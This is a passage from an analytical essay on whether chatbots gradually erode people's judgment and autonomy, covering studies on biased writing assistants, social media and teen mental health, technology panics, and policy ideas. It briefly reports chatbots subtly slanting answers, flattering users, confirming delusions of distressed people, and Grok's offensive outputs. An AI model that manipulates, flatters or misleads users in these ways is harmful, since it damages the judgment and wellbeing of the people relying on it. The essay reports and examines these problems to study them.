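People often fail to notice AI influence even when it isn't gradual. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) describe an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues gave people a slanted writing assistant. Only 10% of participants detected the slant when it matched their own opinion, and only 30% did when it contradicted their opinion. They also describe an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people classified medical images with help from a biased AI. When these people later did the task without the AI, they still made more errors than people who had never had its help.

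These results support the claim that people fail to notice the influence, but they make its slowness less important to the argument. If people can't see a slant in a single sitting, slowing the influence down would do little to hide it further.

### When people's standards move

People's standards can also shift so that they see more harm, not less. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues asked people to judge whether dots were blue or purple. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they began to object to harmless ones. This happened even when the researchers warned them about the effect and paid them to resist it. Levari and colleagues think some social problems may seem intractable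 partly because people broaden what they count as a problem as it becomes less common.

If this is right, growing concern about chatbots is weak evidence of growing harm. People who seldom encounter crude propaganda may start to count a slightly one-sided paragraph about rents as manipulation, so public alarm could rise while the harm was falling. The effect might also work in reverse. If flattery became common, people might call only the most extravagant replies flattery. A slow increase would then be harder to notice, and alarm could fall even as the harm grew.

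Research on visual search has found the opposite effect. When people look for something rare, such as a knife in a suitcase, they miss a larger share of the cases and become less willing to count a doubtful object as what they are looking for. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) describe the conflict between these findings and the dot experiment.

Chatbots' mistakes become rarer as models improve, so it matters which effect applies to people checking their answers. Users will miss a larger share of the remaining mistakes if checking is like searching a suitcase, but will start to question answers that are fine if it is like judging dots. Skimming a long reply for errors seems closer to the suitcase search, while deciding whether a particular sentence is biased seems closer to judging dots.

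### Signs that people are reacting

Many people already say they are worried about AI. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) cites Pew Research Center surveys in which Americans, including frequent AI users, see AI development as more harmful than beneficial. Respondents also recognise that relying too much on chatbots can erode creativity and problem-solving ability. Surveys in Asia, Africa, Europe and Latin America show similar patterns.

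It is therefore hard to argue that the public hasn't noticed the risk. But by late 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together had billions of monthly users. People may think that a habit is bad for others but not for themselves, or that its benefits outweigh the harm. Some notice the harm in their own lives and continue anyway. Buijsman and colleagues mention users of Replika, a companion chatbot, who said they could no longer go for a walk without it.

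Some institutions have acted. In September 2026, the two largest US school districts announced limits on students' use of generative AI (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*). New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Both came almost four years after ChatGPT's release. Whether that was soon enough depends on what students failed to learn in the meantime and how easily they can catch up.

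These limits count against the idea that nobody will react until it is too late. But schools are an easy case, because teachers regularly see what students can do unaided and a district can forbid a tool. Ines, at 27, has no teacher checking her reasoning, and no authority could tell her to stop using her chatbot. Many workplaces also encourage chatbot use. Ghosh and colleagues argue that pressure from employers and markets is making it normal, so a worker who notices her skills slipping may not be free to cut back.

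### Measuring what people don't feel

If users' impressions and public concern are both unreliable guides, researchers have to measure the change directly. Trials that follow users and a comparison group for years would be the most informative, but they would be expensive, and few people would agree to give up chatbots for that long. Developers would also replace the models several times before the results came in, so a three-year trial that began with the chatbots of 2023 would have reported on systems that hardly anyone still used.

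School bans on AI allow a cheaper comparison. Researchers could track how well students in New York write and reason without help, and compare the trend with similar districts that allow AI. The districts would differ in other ways, and students could use chatbots at home, so a small effect would be hard to detect. But the tests would create a record like the one climate scientists had, which is mostly missing for AI's influence on people.

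Developers can test a model much faster. They could write conversations in which a user is about to hand over an important decision, and score whether the model asks what she thinks or decides for her. This would show how the model behaves, but not whether its users stay capable of deciding, because a user who is asked for her opinion every time might still reply "you choose".

A chatbot could also show users a record of their own use. Ines might be surprised to learn that she had asked the chatbot to settle forty disagreements in a year. The record would help her notice a change in her habits, but it couldn't show whether her judgment had worsened. The company would also need to keep and analyse her conversations, which would worsen the privacy problem Schneider describes.

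### Warnings, separate roles and practice

Buijsman and colleagues want designers to prevent the losses as well as measure them. They focus on autonomy within specific areas of skill, such as medicine or driving. They don't regard every loss as bad, since a programmer who becomes worse at writing code alone may be better off if she writes better code with AI. They worry more when people lose control over their own values or the ability to make decisions.

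Their first proposal is for AI systems to warn users when an answer may be wrong. Pilots learn what each warning light means, and radiologists can see when a patient has spoiled a scan by breathing. But an AI system's wrong answers often look just like its right ones, so users can't tell when to be careful. In experiments, popular techniques for explaining an AI's output haven't made people better at rejecting wrong outputs.

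A warning could instead tell the user that her case is unlike the ones the system was trained on, or that the system has overlooked something relevant. For example, NarxCare, an American system that estimates whether a patient is addicted to opioids, can count painkillers the patient bought for a pet. A second program could flag prescriptions from vets. Buijsman and colleagues expect such warnings to help but admit that evidence is lacking. The warnings would also do little for Ines, because no single answer about housing would trigger one. The program would have to examine hundreds of answers together to catch the bias.

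Designers could also give people and AI separate tasks. When a person's main job is to correct an AI that seldom fails, her attention wanders and she gets less practice. The more drivers trust an automated car, the longer they take to react. In one study, the quality of consultants' problem-solving fell by 23% when a language model wrote the first draft of their reports. But drivers who steered for themselves, while the AI only adjusted the feel of the pedal and wheel, reacted as fast as usual.

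Two radiologists normally examine each breast cancer screening scan. In a Swedish trial, one radiologist and an AI each examined the scan instead, and the radiologist formed her opinion without seeing the AI's result. A patient went for further tests if either found signs of cancer. Screening this way detected more cancers with less work.

Ines could do the same by writing down her view of a new housing policy before asking her chatbot. This would take a few minutes, and she could learn something about both answers by comparing them. But a radiologist's employer can require this practice, whereas Ines would have to keep it up herself, even on evenings when she is tired.

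Where people and AI have to share a task, as in programming, Buijsman and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI. Pilots and doctors already have to refresh their skills. People don't need to practise arithmetic in case their calculator fails, because calculators are extremely reliable and their serious failures are easy to spot. It is unclear whether practice would help people recognise an AI's failures. Practice also takes time, so an employer who bought the AI to save time has a reason to cut it.

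### Protecting people's values

Buijsman and colleagues think changes in people's values are harder to detect and repair than lost skills. Testing people without AI help can reveal a lost skill, and practice may restore it. There is no such test for a shift in values, and someone who learns that their values have shifted may feel torn between the old and the new.

Lost abilities are the losses that are easiest to argue are harmful, but they are also the easiest to detect, which is a difficulty for the boiling frog argument.

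Buijsman and colleagues propose "positive friction" to make people more aware of such changes. This means interrupting people's use of a system so that they stop and think. A chatbot might ask Ines what matters to her in a job before it recommends one. Koralus's question-asking agents would take this further. Researchers have tried friction in areas such as privacy settings, but there is still little evidence that it protects people's values. Users may also learn to click through the questions, as they do with cookie notices.

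Buijsman and colleagues also want systems to adapt to each user's values instead of pulling users towards the mostly Western values of current models. This would help a user in Lagos or Hanoi whose chatbot keeps assuming that she should put her career before her parents. But it could make sycophancy worse. A chatbot that adapted to Ines at 27 would treat her new politics as a given, and she would be even less likely to hear the other side. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that personalisation has risks for privacy and bias, but their proposal also needs a way to distinguish respecting a person's values from telling her what she wants to hear.

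### Alternatives to chat

Ghosh and colleagues think much of the problem comes from the chat format. A spreadsheet shows the formula behind each number, but a chatbot usually gives a single answer and then suggests what to ask next, which makes it less natural to dispute the answer.

Ghosh and colleagues would like more AI tools with sliders, simulations and structured searches. With one, Ines could change the assumptions in a model of her city's housing market and see how rents responded. She would still have to decide which question to ask and what the result meant. They mention Google's NotebookLM, which works from documents the user uploads and cites them in its answers, as a step in this direction. For chat, they suggest that models offer several perspectives on questions without one right answer.

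These tools would take more effort to use, and some people would lose a great deal if chat disappeared. Ghosh and colleagues accept that chat helps language learners, some disabled people and anyone who struggles with ordinary software. They object only to chat becoming the standard way to use AI, and they call for research to test the alternatives.

The chat format may not be the main cause. X's feed, which has no conversational partner, changed people's political priorities in seven weeks. A simulation of the housing market can also be biased, since someone has to choose its assumptions, and a precise-looking graph may be more convincing than a paragraph. The strongest reason to move away from chat is that people would get more practice comparing sources and framing questions.

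### Oversight and law

Schneider ends her article with six recommendations. She wants clearer user agreements, mandatory external safety boards, and rules that require companies to report users' problems quickly to safety experts and those boards. She also calls for more research into chatbots as sources of knowledge, better public education about their dangers, and international agreements to reduce rivalry in the development of these systems.

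The boards would be the most useful of these measures for catching slow change, because they could compare a company's models over several years without waiting for anyone to complain. Better user support depends on complaints, but people whose beliefs a chatbot had apparently distorted still rated the conversations highly. Education may also achieve less than Schneider hopes, since warnings didn't protect people in the experiments with writing assistants or with dots. It could still build public support for the other measures.

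Boards also have drawbacks. To judge how a chatbot adapts to its users, reviewers would need to see real conversations or detailed summaries of them. Members who work with the same companies for years could also get used to practices that would have shocked them at the start. Fixed tests, repeated every year and published, would make that less likely.

Schneider anticipates the complaint that all this is regulatory overreach. She replies that research and education produce a more capable workforce, and that oversight keeps people from rejecting the technology altogether because of its dangers. The first point justifies research and education, but not mandatory boards. The second is doubtful because billions of people use chatbots despite their worries. A better defence is that users can't inspect these systems, and companies have little reason to publicise harm their customers haven't noticed.

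The European Union's AI Act already covers some gradual harms. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The Act's preamble says that this harm can accumulate over time, so a company couldn't defend a companion chatbot that used guilt to isolate its users just by pointing out that no single message did much harm.

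Ines's chatbot would be much harder to bring under the ban. Nobody designed its bias against rent control, each of its answers may be accurate, and a changed opinion about housing policy is not obviously a significant harm. The ban can cover gradual harm, but a regulator still has to identify a forbidden technique and show how it affected people's decisions.

### Paternalism in defence of autonomy

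Measures to protect people's autonomy can override their choices. If Ines likes quick answers, a chatbot that makes her reflect before it replies treats her as though she can't be trusted to run her own life. Making her reflect is also a kind of nudge, since a designer decides when she should think harder.

This objection has little force against some of the proposals. Yearly tests of a company's models don't restrict its users, and a clear explanation of what goes into a profile helps them choose. Limits on AI in elementary schools restrict people, but adults already decide what young children study, and children can't judge which skills they will later miss. A moratorium that includes 17-year-olds, some of whom use AI as a patient tutor, is harder to justify. In the Turkish experiment, the version that gave hints did students little or no harm, so a ban on all AI would prevent useful practice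 along with the harmful kind.

A setting that adults choose for themselves is easier to defend than one that a company or government imposes on them, because it holds them to their own decision. Ines, for example, could tell her chatbot to ask for her opinion before it answers any political question, and to remind her of that request if she tries to switch the setting off. But the people who choose such a setting will probably be those who already worry about their judgment, while the most dependent users leave it off.

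Turning the setting on by default could reach more of them. The chatbot could clearly tell users that it is on and let them turn it off in a few seconds. Some users would find this irritating, and a critic could fairly ask why a company should decide which topics call for reflection. But having a chatbot answer immediately is also a company's decision, and users can reject the slower default more easily than they can detect a bias in the fast one.

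The case for interfering also depends on why people carry on. Someone who doesn't know what a chatbot is doing to her judgment hasn't really agreed to it, and telling her, or making her pause, respects her wish to govern herself. Someone who knows the risks and still prefers the convenience has made a choice, even if others think it a poor one. The resigned users want to change but can't. They need an employer who lets them work without AI, or a service that doesn't require their personal data, rather than protection from their own choices.

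## The objections that the harm is exaggerated, old or already done

Safety boards, school bans and slower default settings have drawbacks, and a sceptic can fairly ask what people would gain from them. Earlier generations feared technologies that now seem harmless. Much of what critics say about chatbots also applies to books, advertising and parents. And if people's judgment was already poor before ChatGPT, there may be little left to protect.

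### Radio, comics and television

The number of radio sets in the United States rose from 6,000 in 1922 to 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of hundreds of children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. She compared them to alcoholics, but many parents today would be pleased if their children listened to radio plays.

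Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, uses Preston's study to introduce a cycle with four stages. People become frightened of a new technology. Politicians take up the cause and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they start again with the same questions that earlier scientists asked about the last technology. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and people worry about that instead. In 1954, for example, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comics for juvenile delinquency. His book helped bring in laws restricting comics, but teenage aggression remained a problem, and people later blamed it on video games and song lyrics. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) mentions similar alarms about privacy when portable cameras and, later, drones were new, and suggests that some worries about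 AI may fade in the same way.

Anyone who puts chatbots on this list mainly disputes the seriousness premise. A critic who thinks chatbots hardly affect how people think also disputes the small-loss premise.

### What a false alarm proves

If people panic about almost every new technology, their panic is poor evidence of harm. Suppose that 10% of new technologies do serious harm, and that people panic about 90% of the harmful ones and 80% of the others. Panic about a technology would then raise the chance that it is harmful only from 10% to 11%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why public alarm about chatbots may be very weak evidence of harm. The alarm doesn't make harm less likely, however. To show that chatbots are safe, a critic needs evidence about chatbots, such as the argument by Simon, Altay and Mercier that people's limited attention restricts the spread of AI misinformation.

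The history of panics doesn't show that harmful technologies are rare, because lists of panics leave out alarms that turned out to be right, such as those about cigarettes and leaded petrol. Fears can also fade without anyone refuting them. Orben writes that evidence didn't calm people's concerns in any of the cases she discusses, and that society moved on to the next technology. The detection premise predicts much the same thing, since people who get used to a harm stop remarking on it. So the fact that few people now worry about television is weak evidence that it did no damage.

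Psychologists can explain some of the alarm without assuming any harm. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe it corrupts the young. So older people may fear chatbots because the technology is unfamiliar to them. But the same finding also fits Schneider's suggestion that people who grow up with a technology can't see what it does to them.

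Orben thinks the past is often too different from the future to be a good guide, and she doesn't argue that past panics show new technologies to be safe. She complains that research starts too late and takes too long. She cites David Collingridge's 1980 argument that by the time a technology's bad effects are apparent, society has arranged itself around the technology and can control it only slowly and at great expense. Critics of technology panics often draw on her paper, but it supports the part of the detection premise that says people won't correct the harm in time.

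### Social media and young people's well-being

Social media is a better test than radio, because it is recent, researchers have studied it closely, and Schneider's argument relies on it. She cites the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who wrote *The Anxious Generation* (2024). In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue that social media is not reasonably safe for adolescents as they ordinarily use it. They also argue that its spread in the early 2010s substantially contributed to the rise in teenage mental illness in many Western countries, but accept that this is harder to establish.

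They know of no researcher who denies that millions of adolescents a year suffer direct harms such as cyberbullying and sexual blackmail. The dispute is about gradual harms such as growing anxiety and depression, which are the ones that resemble a slow boil.

The psychologist Candice Odgers, who reviewed Haidt's book in *Nature*, objected that researchers had looked for large effects and found only small ones or none. She added that troubled teenagers may use social media more because they are troubled. *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?* (Cotton and Gleeson, 2026) also describes the link as weak. In an earlier analysis by Orben and Andrew Przybylski, technology use accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in teenagers' well-being. *Scientific American*, as quoted in Future, an online magazine run by investors, wrote that eating potatoes has nearly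 the same association with well-being.

Half a percent of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about .07, slightly more than the correlation between a batter's skill and the result of one turn at bat. Haidt's supporters can't easily reply that the effect adds up over time, as a batter's skill does, because many of the teenagers surveyed had been using technology for years and any accumulated effect should already have shown in their answers. But they can say that people report their own screen time inaccurately, which makes a real correlation look smaller.

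The historical evidence is also mixed. Haidt and Rausch point out that 15-year-olds' life satisfaction fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018. But according to UDLAP's summary of the *World Happiness Report 2026*, young people in most countries are happier than they were two decades ago. Both findings can be true because they cover different periods and groups of countries. Still, social media spread almost everywhere, so if it is the main cause of the decline in some places, something must have protected young people in the others.

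### Experiments on cutting back

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning people to use social media less. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten such trials with 1,491 participants and found that cutting back reduced depression symptoms by an average of 0.25 standard deviations. On that estimate, the average person who cut back ended up less depressed than about 60% of those who didn't. The results varied considerably between trials. Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who expect to feel better often say that they do.

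Burnell, Meter and colleagues pooled 32 studies in *The effects of social media restriction* (2025). According to Dolan's *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (2026), they found a modest gain in well-being, but other reviews put the overall effect near zero.

Dolan also describes four new experiments by Abigail Bradley, Andrea Howard and colleagues, with more than 870 young adults. In three of them, 644 people who used social media for nearly three hours a day used it as usual for a week, and then some had to limit their three main apps to 30 minutes a day for three weeks. The researchers checked participants' screen-time records each week and asked about depression, anxiety, loneliness, mood and how independent they felt in their choices. The limits didn't improve their mental health.

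Ferguson (2026), in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health*, compares the case against social media to the earlier case against violent video games. Many studies linked violent games to aggression, but newer studies, whose researchers had registered their analysis plans in advance, did not find the link. He thinks the evidence against social media was never even that strong. He says that once researchers account for personality, family and school, the time a young person spends on social media predicts "basically zero" about their mental health.

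The new experiments weaken Haidt's case less than this suggests, because most participants broke the rules. Those with a cap reduced their use by only about 12 to 29 minutes a day, so they probably still spent more than two hours on social media. The experiments are good evidence that telling young adults to cut back achieves little, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if they did cut back to half an hour.

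### Badly affected minorities and short studies

A small average effect can still harm many people. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* summary cites the Happier Lives Institute, which argues that an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, which most scholars would consider trivial, could do substantial harm across millions of users. Suppose depression scores follow a bell curve and the worst tenth of teenagers need treatment. If everyone's score worsened by 0.09 standard deviations, the share above the same threshold would rise to about 11.7%. In a country with ten million teenagers, about 170,000 more would need treatment.

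The effect may also be concentrated in certain groups. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (2026) followed 1,195 Australians for years. Among those who used social media for more than two hours a day, about 6 more in every 100 (plausibly 3 to 10) had serious depressive symptoms a year later than among those who used it for less than one hour. The estimated risks were greatest at ages 12 and 13. The study was observational, so other differences between the teenagers may explain part of the gap, but it adds evidence about an age group that the trials, which have mostly tested adults, say little about. Gilbert (2026), in *Delaying children’s first use of social media may protect mental health*, also reports research suggesting that the age at which children start matters.

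The trials are also short. Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, found that symptoms of depression fell by about a quarter during a week with less social media. This wasn't a randomised trial, and nobody knows whether the improvement lasted. A short break could exaggerate the benefit, because a change of routine is pleasant at first, or miss most of it, if friendships and sleep habits take months to recover.

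*Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health, sleep, physical activity* (2026) points out another limitation, which is that most trials change the habits of individuals, while the public debate is about whole societies. A teenager who quits Instagram on her own may simply lose touch with her friends. Haidt and Rausch describe a study in which Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students how much money they would want for giving up an app for a month. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. If most other students on their campus also gave up the app, the average student would pay to take part.

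Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, in force since December 2025, could show what happens when teenagers leave the platforms together, but only if they leave. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the under-16s in one study were still using the restricted platforms three months after the ban took effect.

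Even experts who examine the question carefully draw on different evidence. In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescents and found that less than 1% of the reports' sources overlapped.

### From social media to chatbots

Haidt and Rausch think policymakers should act if social media is probably harmful, without waiting for near certainty. They argue that if the alarm is false, children lose little by waiting until 16 to open an account, but if it is true, doing nothing will leave millions with worse mental health. Children may lose more by waiting than Haidt and Rausch suggest, since in a survey they cite, 52% of American teenagers said that what they see on social media makes them feel more accepted or supported. The argument is also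 harder to apply to chatbots, because an adult who gives one up may lose a tutor or a quick source of medical information, so a mistaken restriction would do more harm.

More basically, the dispute over social media is limited as evidence about the boiling frog argument because it is mostly about mood, whereas the argument is about autonomy. A few trials have measured both mood and felt autonomy. Walsh, Regan and colleagues (2024), in *Does Putting Down Your Smartphone Make You Happier?*, found that people who restricted all their digital media felt more autonomous and more satisfied with life. Those who restricted only social media became more mindful but also reported more negative emotion. But people can feel autonomous without being so. Ines feels that she makes up her own mind about rent control, and a survey would record that feeling whether or not it was accurate. Tests of what people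 can do without AI, such as supervised maths exams, are more relevant evidence of whether they have lost ability.

Regret is more closely connected with autonomy than mood is. When Haidt and Rausch surveyed Americans aged 18 to 27, 34% wished Instagram had never existed. The figure was 47% for TikTok and 50% for X, but only 15% for YouTube. The respondents' age makes it hard to dismiss these answers as older people's fear of something unfamiliar. Some respondents may be repeating what they have read in the news, but Bursztyn's students backed up a similar view by saying they would pay to leave together. The surveys support the seriousness premise because they suggest that many people are living in a way they wouldn't choose. They also count against the claim that people fail to notice, since these young people, like Schneider's resigned users, know what they dislike but can't easily escape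 it alone.

### Writing and borrowed minds

Another objection to the novelty premise is that people have always let other people and tools do part of their thinking. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a god who invents writing and offers it to an Egyptian king as an aid to memory. The king replies that writing will make people forgetful, because they will rely on external marks, and that they will seem wise when they aren't. Socrates adds that a written text can't answer questions and only repeats the same words.

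The king was probably right about memory, since few people today can recite an epic. Most of us think the exchange was worth it, because writing lets people compare sources, follow long proofs and learn from the dead. We grew up with writing, so our approval could be an adaptive preference. But we can also name abilities that literate people gained, so we have a reason to approve beyond being used to the loss. A defender of chatbots can hope for a similar exchange, but would have to say which abilities chatbots give people and show that users acquire them.

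In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further and argued that tools can be part of a person's mind. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps useful facts in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, as someone else would remember it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because he always has it with him, consults it easily and trusts it automatically.

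If a chatbot can be part of Ines's mind in the same way, testing her without it may be as unfair as testing Otto's memory without his notebook. Her ability to plan an essay or judge an argument would then belong to Ines and her chatbot together, and that shared ability may be improving.

The extended mind defence gives Ines a good reply to some studies of lost skills, but it makes the worry about manipulation more serious. Otto wrote the notes in his notebook himself, whereas a company trains Ines's chatbot and can change it overnight. If the chatbot is part of her mind, the company can alter part of her mind without asking her. Secretly changing an entry in Otto's notebook would be like tampering with his memory, which is worse than giving him bad advice. The defence also requires automatic trust, so the more Ines checks the chatbot to guard against such changes, the less it resembles Otto's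 notebook.

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, accept that earlier aids such as writing and arithmetic often reorganised people's thinking without weakening it. They think generative AI is different because it also explains, weighs evidence and makes recommendations. This does distinguish it from notebooks and calculators, but less clearly from lawyers, priests and family doctors, who have long weighed evidence for others and told them what to do. In the past, however, only the rich could have had an adviser on hand for every message and quarrel.

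Neil Levy, who defended many nudges as a kind of advice, gives a broader version of the objection in *Bad Beliefs* (2021). Most people who accept that humans are warming the climate believe it because they trust scientists, not because they have examined the evidence. People who deny it may reason equally well but trust the wrong sources. Levy concludes that good thinking has always been a shared activity, and that people who try to work everything out for themselves often end up with worse beliefs.

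If Levy is right, it is normal for Ines to rely on others for her view of rent control. But his argument also gives a reason to worry about chatbots. People who depend on signs of whom to trust can end up trusting the wrong sources when those signs become misleading, even if their own abilities haven't changed. Levy calls this epistemic pollution, and chatbot text that sounds expert whether or not it is right could be an example. Shared thinking also works best when people can catch one another's mistakes, which is harder if most of them asked the same chatbot.

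### Five claimed differences

Families, schools, newspapers and advertisers have all shaped people's beliefs, often more strongly than any chatbot has. Parents typically choose a child's language and school, often pass on their religion and politics, and talk to the child for eighteen years. But strong influence doesn't always do great harm. Parents also teach children to reason and to trust themselves, which is why relational theorists treat good upbringing as a source of autonomy. To defend the novelty premise, critics of chatbots must therefore identify something that makes chatbots' influence more harmful than these older influences. They usually cite personalisation, conversation, scale, commercial control and the small number of sources that users share.

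Personalisation is the weakest of these. A chatbot may know Ines better than any newspaper could, but her mother knows her better still. In the largest persuasion experiment, information about the user added little to the persuasive effect, though nobody has tested a profile built over months.

Socrates complained that writing can't answer questions. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot can respond to Ines's objections. Salesmen and neighbours can too, but AI was more persuasive than even champion debaters, apparently because it could write more and faster. The new element therefore seems to be the amount of argument a chatbot can produce on demand.

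Radio reached large audiences long before chatbots did. By 1936, about nine in ten New York households had a radio, and children in them listened for between one and three hours a day. Chatbots can also reach large audiences, but they give each person individual replies, which a radio presenter couldn't do and a friend could do for only a few people.

People have also relied on a few common sources before, such as a national church or a handful of television channels. But everyone could hear the same sermon or broadcast and complain about it together, whereas chatbots answer in private. *Grok, Is This True?* (Kreuder, 2025) describes how xAI's chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa while replying to posts about baseball, and praised Hitler two months later. These episodes show that a change to one system can alter what it tells a great many people at once. They came to light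 quickly because the remarks were outrageous and appeared in public posts, but a mild slant in private answers would be much harder to spot.

Commercial control is the least new feature of AI influence. Newspaper owners have long pushed their own politics, and soap companies sponsored radio serials to sell soap. Commercial control does distinguish chatbots from families, though, because Ines's mother earns nothing by keeping her on the phone.

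No earlier influence had all these features together, but every new medium combines old features in a new way. In 1935 the director of the Child Study Association of America thought radio was worse than anything before it, because "no locks will keep this intruder out". She was right that radio was different, but the difference mattered less than she feared. A new combination is a reason to measure the harm, but nobody has yet compared the effects of years of chatbot use with those of years of television or partisan newspapers.

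The objection that the harm is old also leaves open how common it could become and where to start reducing it. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* argues that AI-made fakes used for blackmail raise no new moral question, because everyone already knows that blackmail is wrong. That is true, but an old kind of wrong can become far more common. Even if chatbots do only what advertising has always done, it might make sense to start with chatbots, because a few companies make the leading ones and could change them faster than anyone could reform advertising.

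### Whether there was a healthy baseline

Some critics agree that outside influences can ruin people's judgment and power over their lives, but think this happened long before chatbots. The share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, a period mostly too early for chatbots to be the cause. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 questions of American policy from 1981 to 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. Other researchers reply that rich and middle-income Americans want the same thing on most questions, so ordinary people often get their way too. If the critics are right, arguments about gradual disempowerment are also wrong to assume that societies now serve people fairly well.

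This objection disputes the novelty premise. Its extreme form also disputes the small-loss premise, because people with no independent judgment have none to lose. The extreme form isn't believable, since people with poor literacy still choose friends, notice when a shop cheats them and change their minds about politicians. The boiling frog argument also requires only that people would think less well with chatbots than without them, not that they thought well in the past.

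A poor baseline could make that difference larger or smaller. People who already struggle to judge evidence may be easier to mislead, as Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments suggest. But someone who gets her medical advice from rumours has more to gain from a fairly accurate chatbot than a doctor has. The conversations that weakened belief in conspiracy theories suggest that a chatbot can sometimes repair damage from other influences.

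### Whether the slow boil is a distraction

Another objection is that warnings about gradual harm draw attention away from people whom technology is hurting now. Someone could accept all five premises of the boiling frog argument and still think it is a poor guide to what society should do first.

The visible harms are serious. Haidt and Rausch describe an internal study of Instagram users in which 13% of those aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. Chatbots have confirmed the delusions of people in distress. Regulators have limited staff, and inspectors who check chatbots for a slight political slant have less time to investigate sexual predators.

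Orben gives the complaint some historical support. She describes the argument that technology panics let politicians avoid harder subjects, such as racial justice and the quality of schools. Comics, for example, were an easier target than other possible causes of delinquency. Some neglected causes may also matter more than technology. According to CommBox's repost of the *World Happiness Report 2026*, going from a low to a high sense of belonging at school was associated with four times as large a gain in life satisfaction for girls in Britain and Ireland as going from high to low social media use. In a sample of 47 countries, it was six times as large. These are associations, so they don't show that a programme to improve belonging would do four times as much good as a limit on social media.

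Critics of chatbots can reply that attention to gradual harms doesn't always reduce attention to visible ones. An external board that reads conversations to find users in danger could use the same access to measure slow changes in the advice chatbots give. Visible harms also have victims who can sue and journalists who report on them, while a gradual loss may have no advocate until late. If Collingridge is right, the loss will be much harder to correct by then.

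When visible and slow harms compete for resources, the visible ones should usually come first, because the evidence for them is better and delay hurts people who are already suffering. But this is mainly an argument against expensive measures to prevent slow harm. For example, a yearly test of whether chatbots favour one side of common political disputes would divert little from protecting children.

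### Which objections fit together

Critics often raise several of these objections at once, but some of them conflict. If television and partisan news had ruined people's judgment before chatbots arrived, the people who warned about television were right, and critics can't also call those warnings false alarms. Likewise, the claim that chatbots just repeat what social media has done is reassuring only if social media did little harm.

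A critic could argue that all media have small effects and that chatbots will be no different. The weak correlations for social media support this view. Another critic could argue that advertising, feeds and partisan news have done serious damage and that chatbots are merely the latest example. Both positions are consistent, but anyone who holds the second has accepted that gradual influence can do serious harm, and needs a further reason to think that more of it would do no more damage.

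A critic could argue that the damage has a limit. Someone who already believes whatever she reads can't become much more gullible, just as a tenth advertisement for the same soap may do less than the first. But harm can also grow faster than its causes. A person can cope with one unreliable source by checking it against others, but not once the others have become unreliable too. Researchers could test for a limit by measuring whether chatbots change the judgment of heavy social media users less than that of people who rarely use social media.
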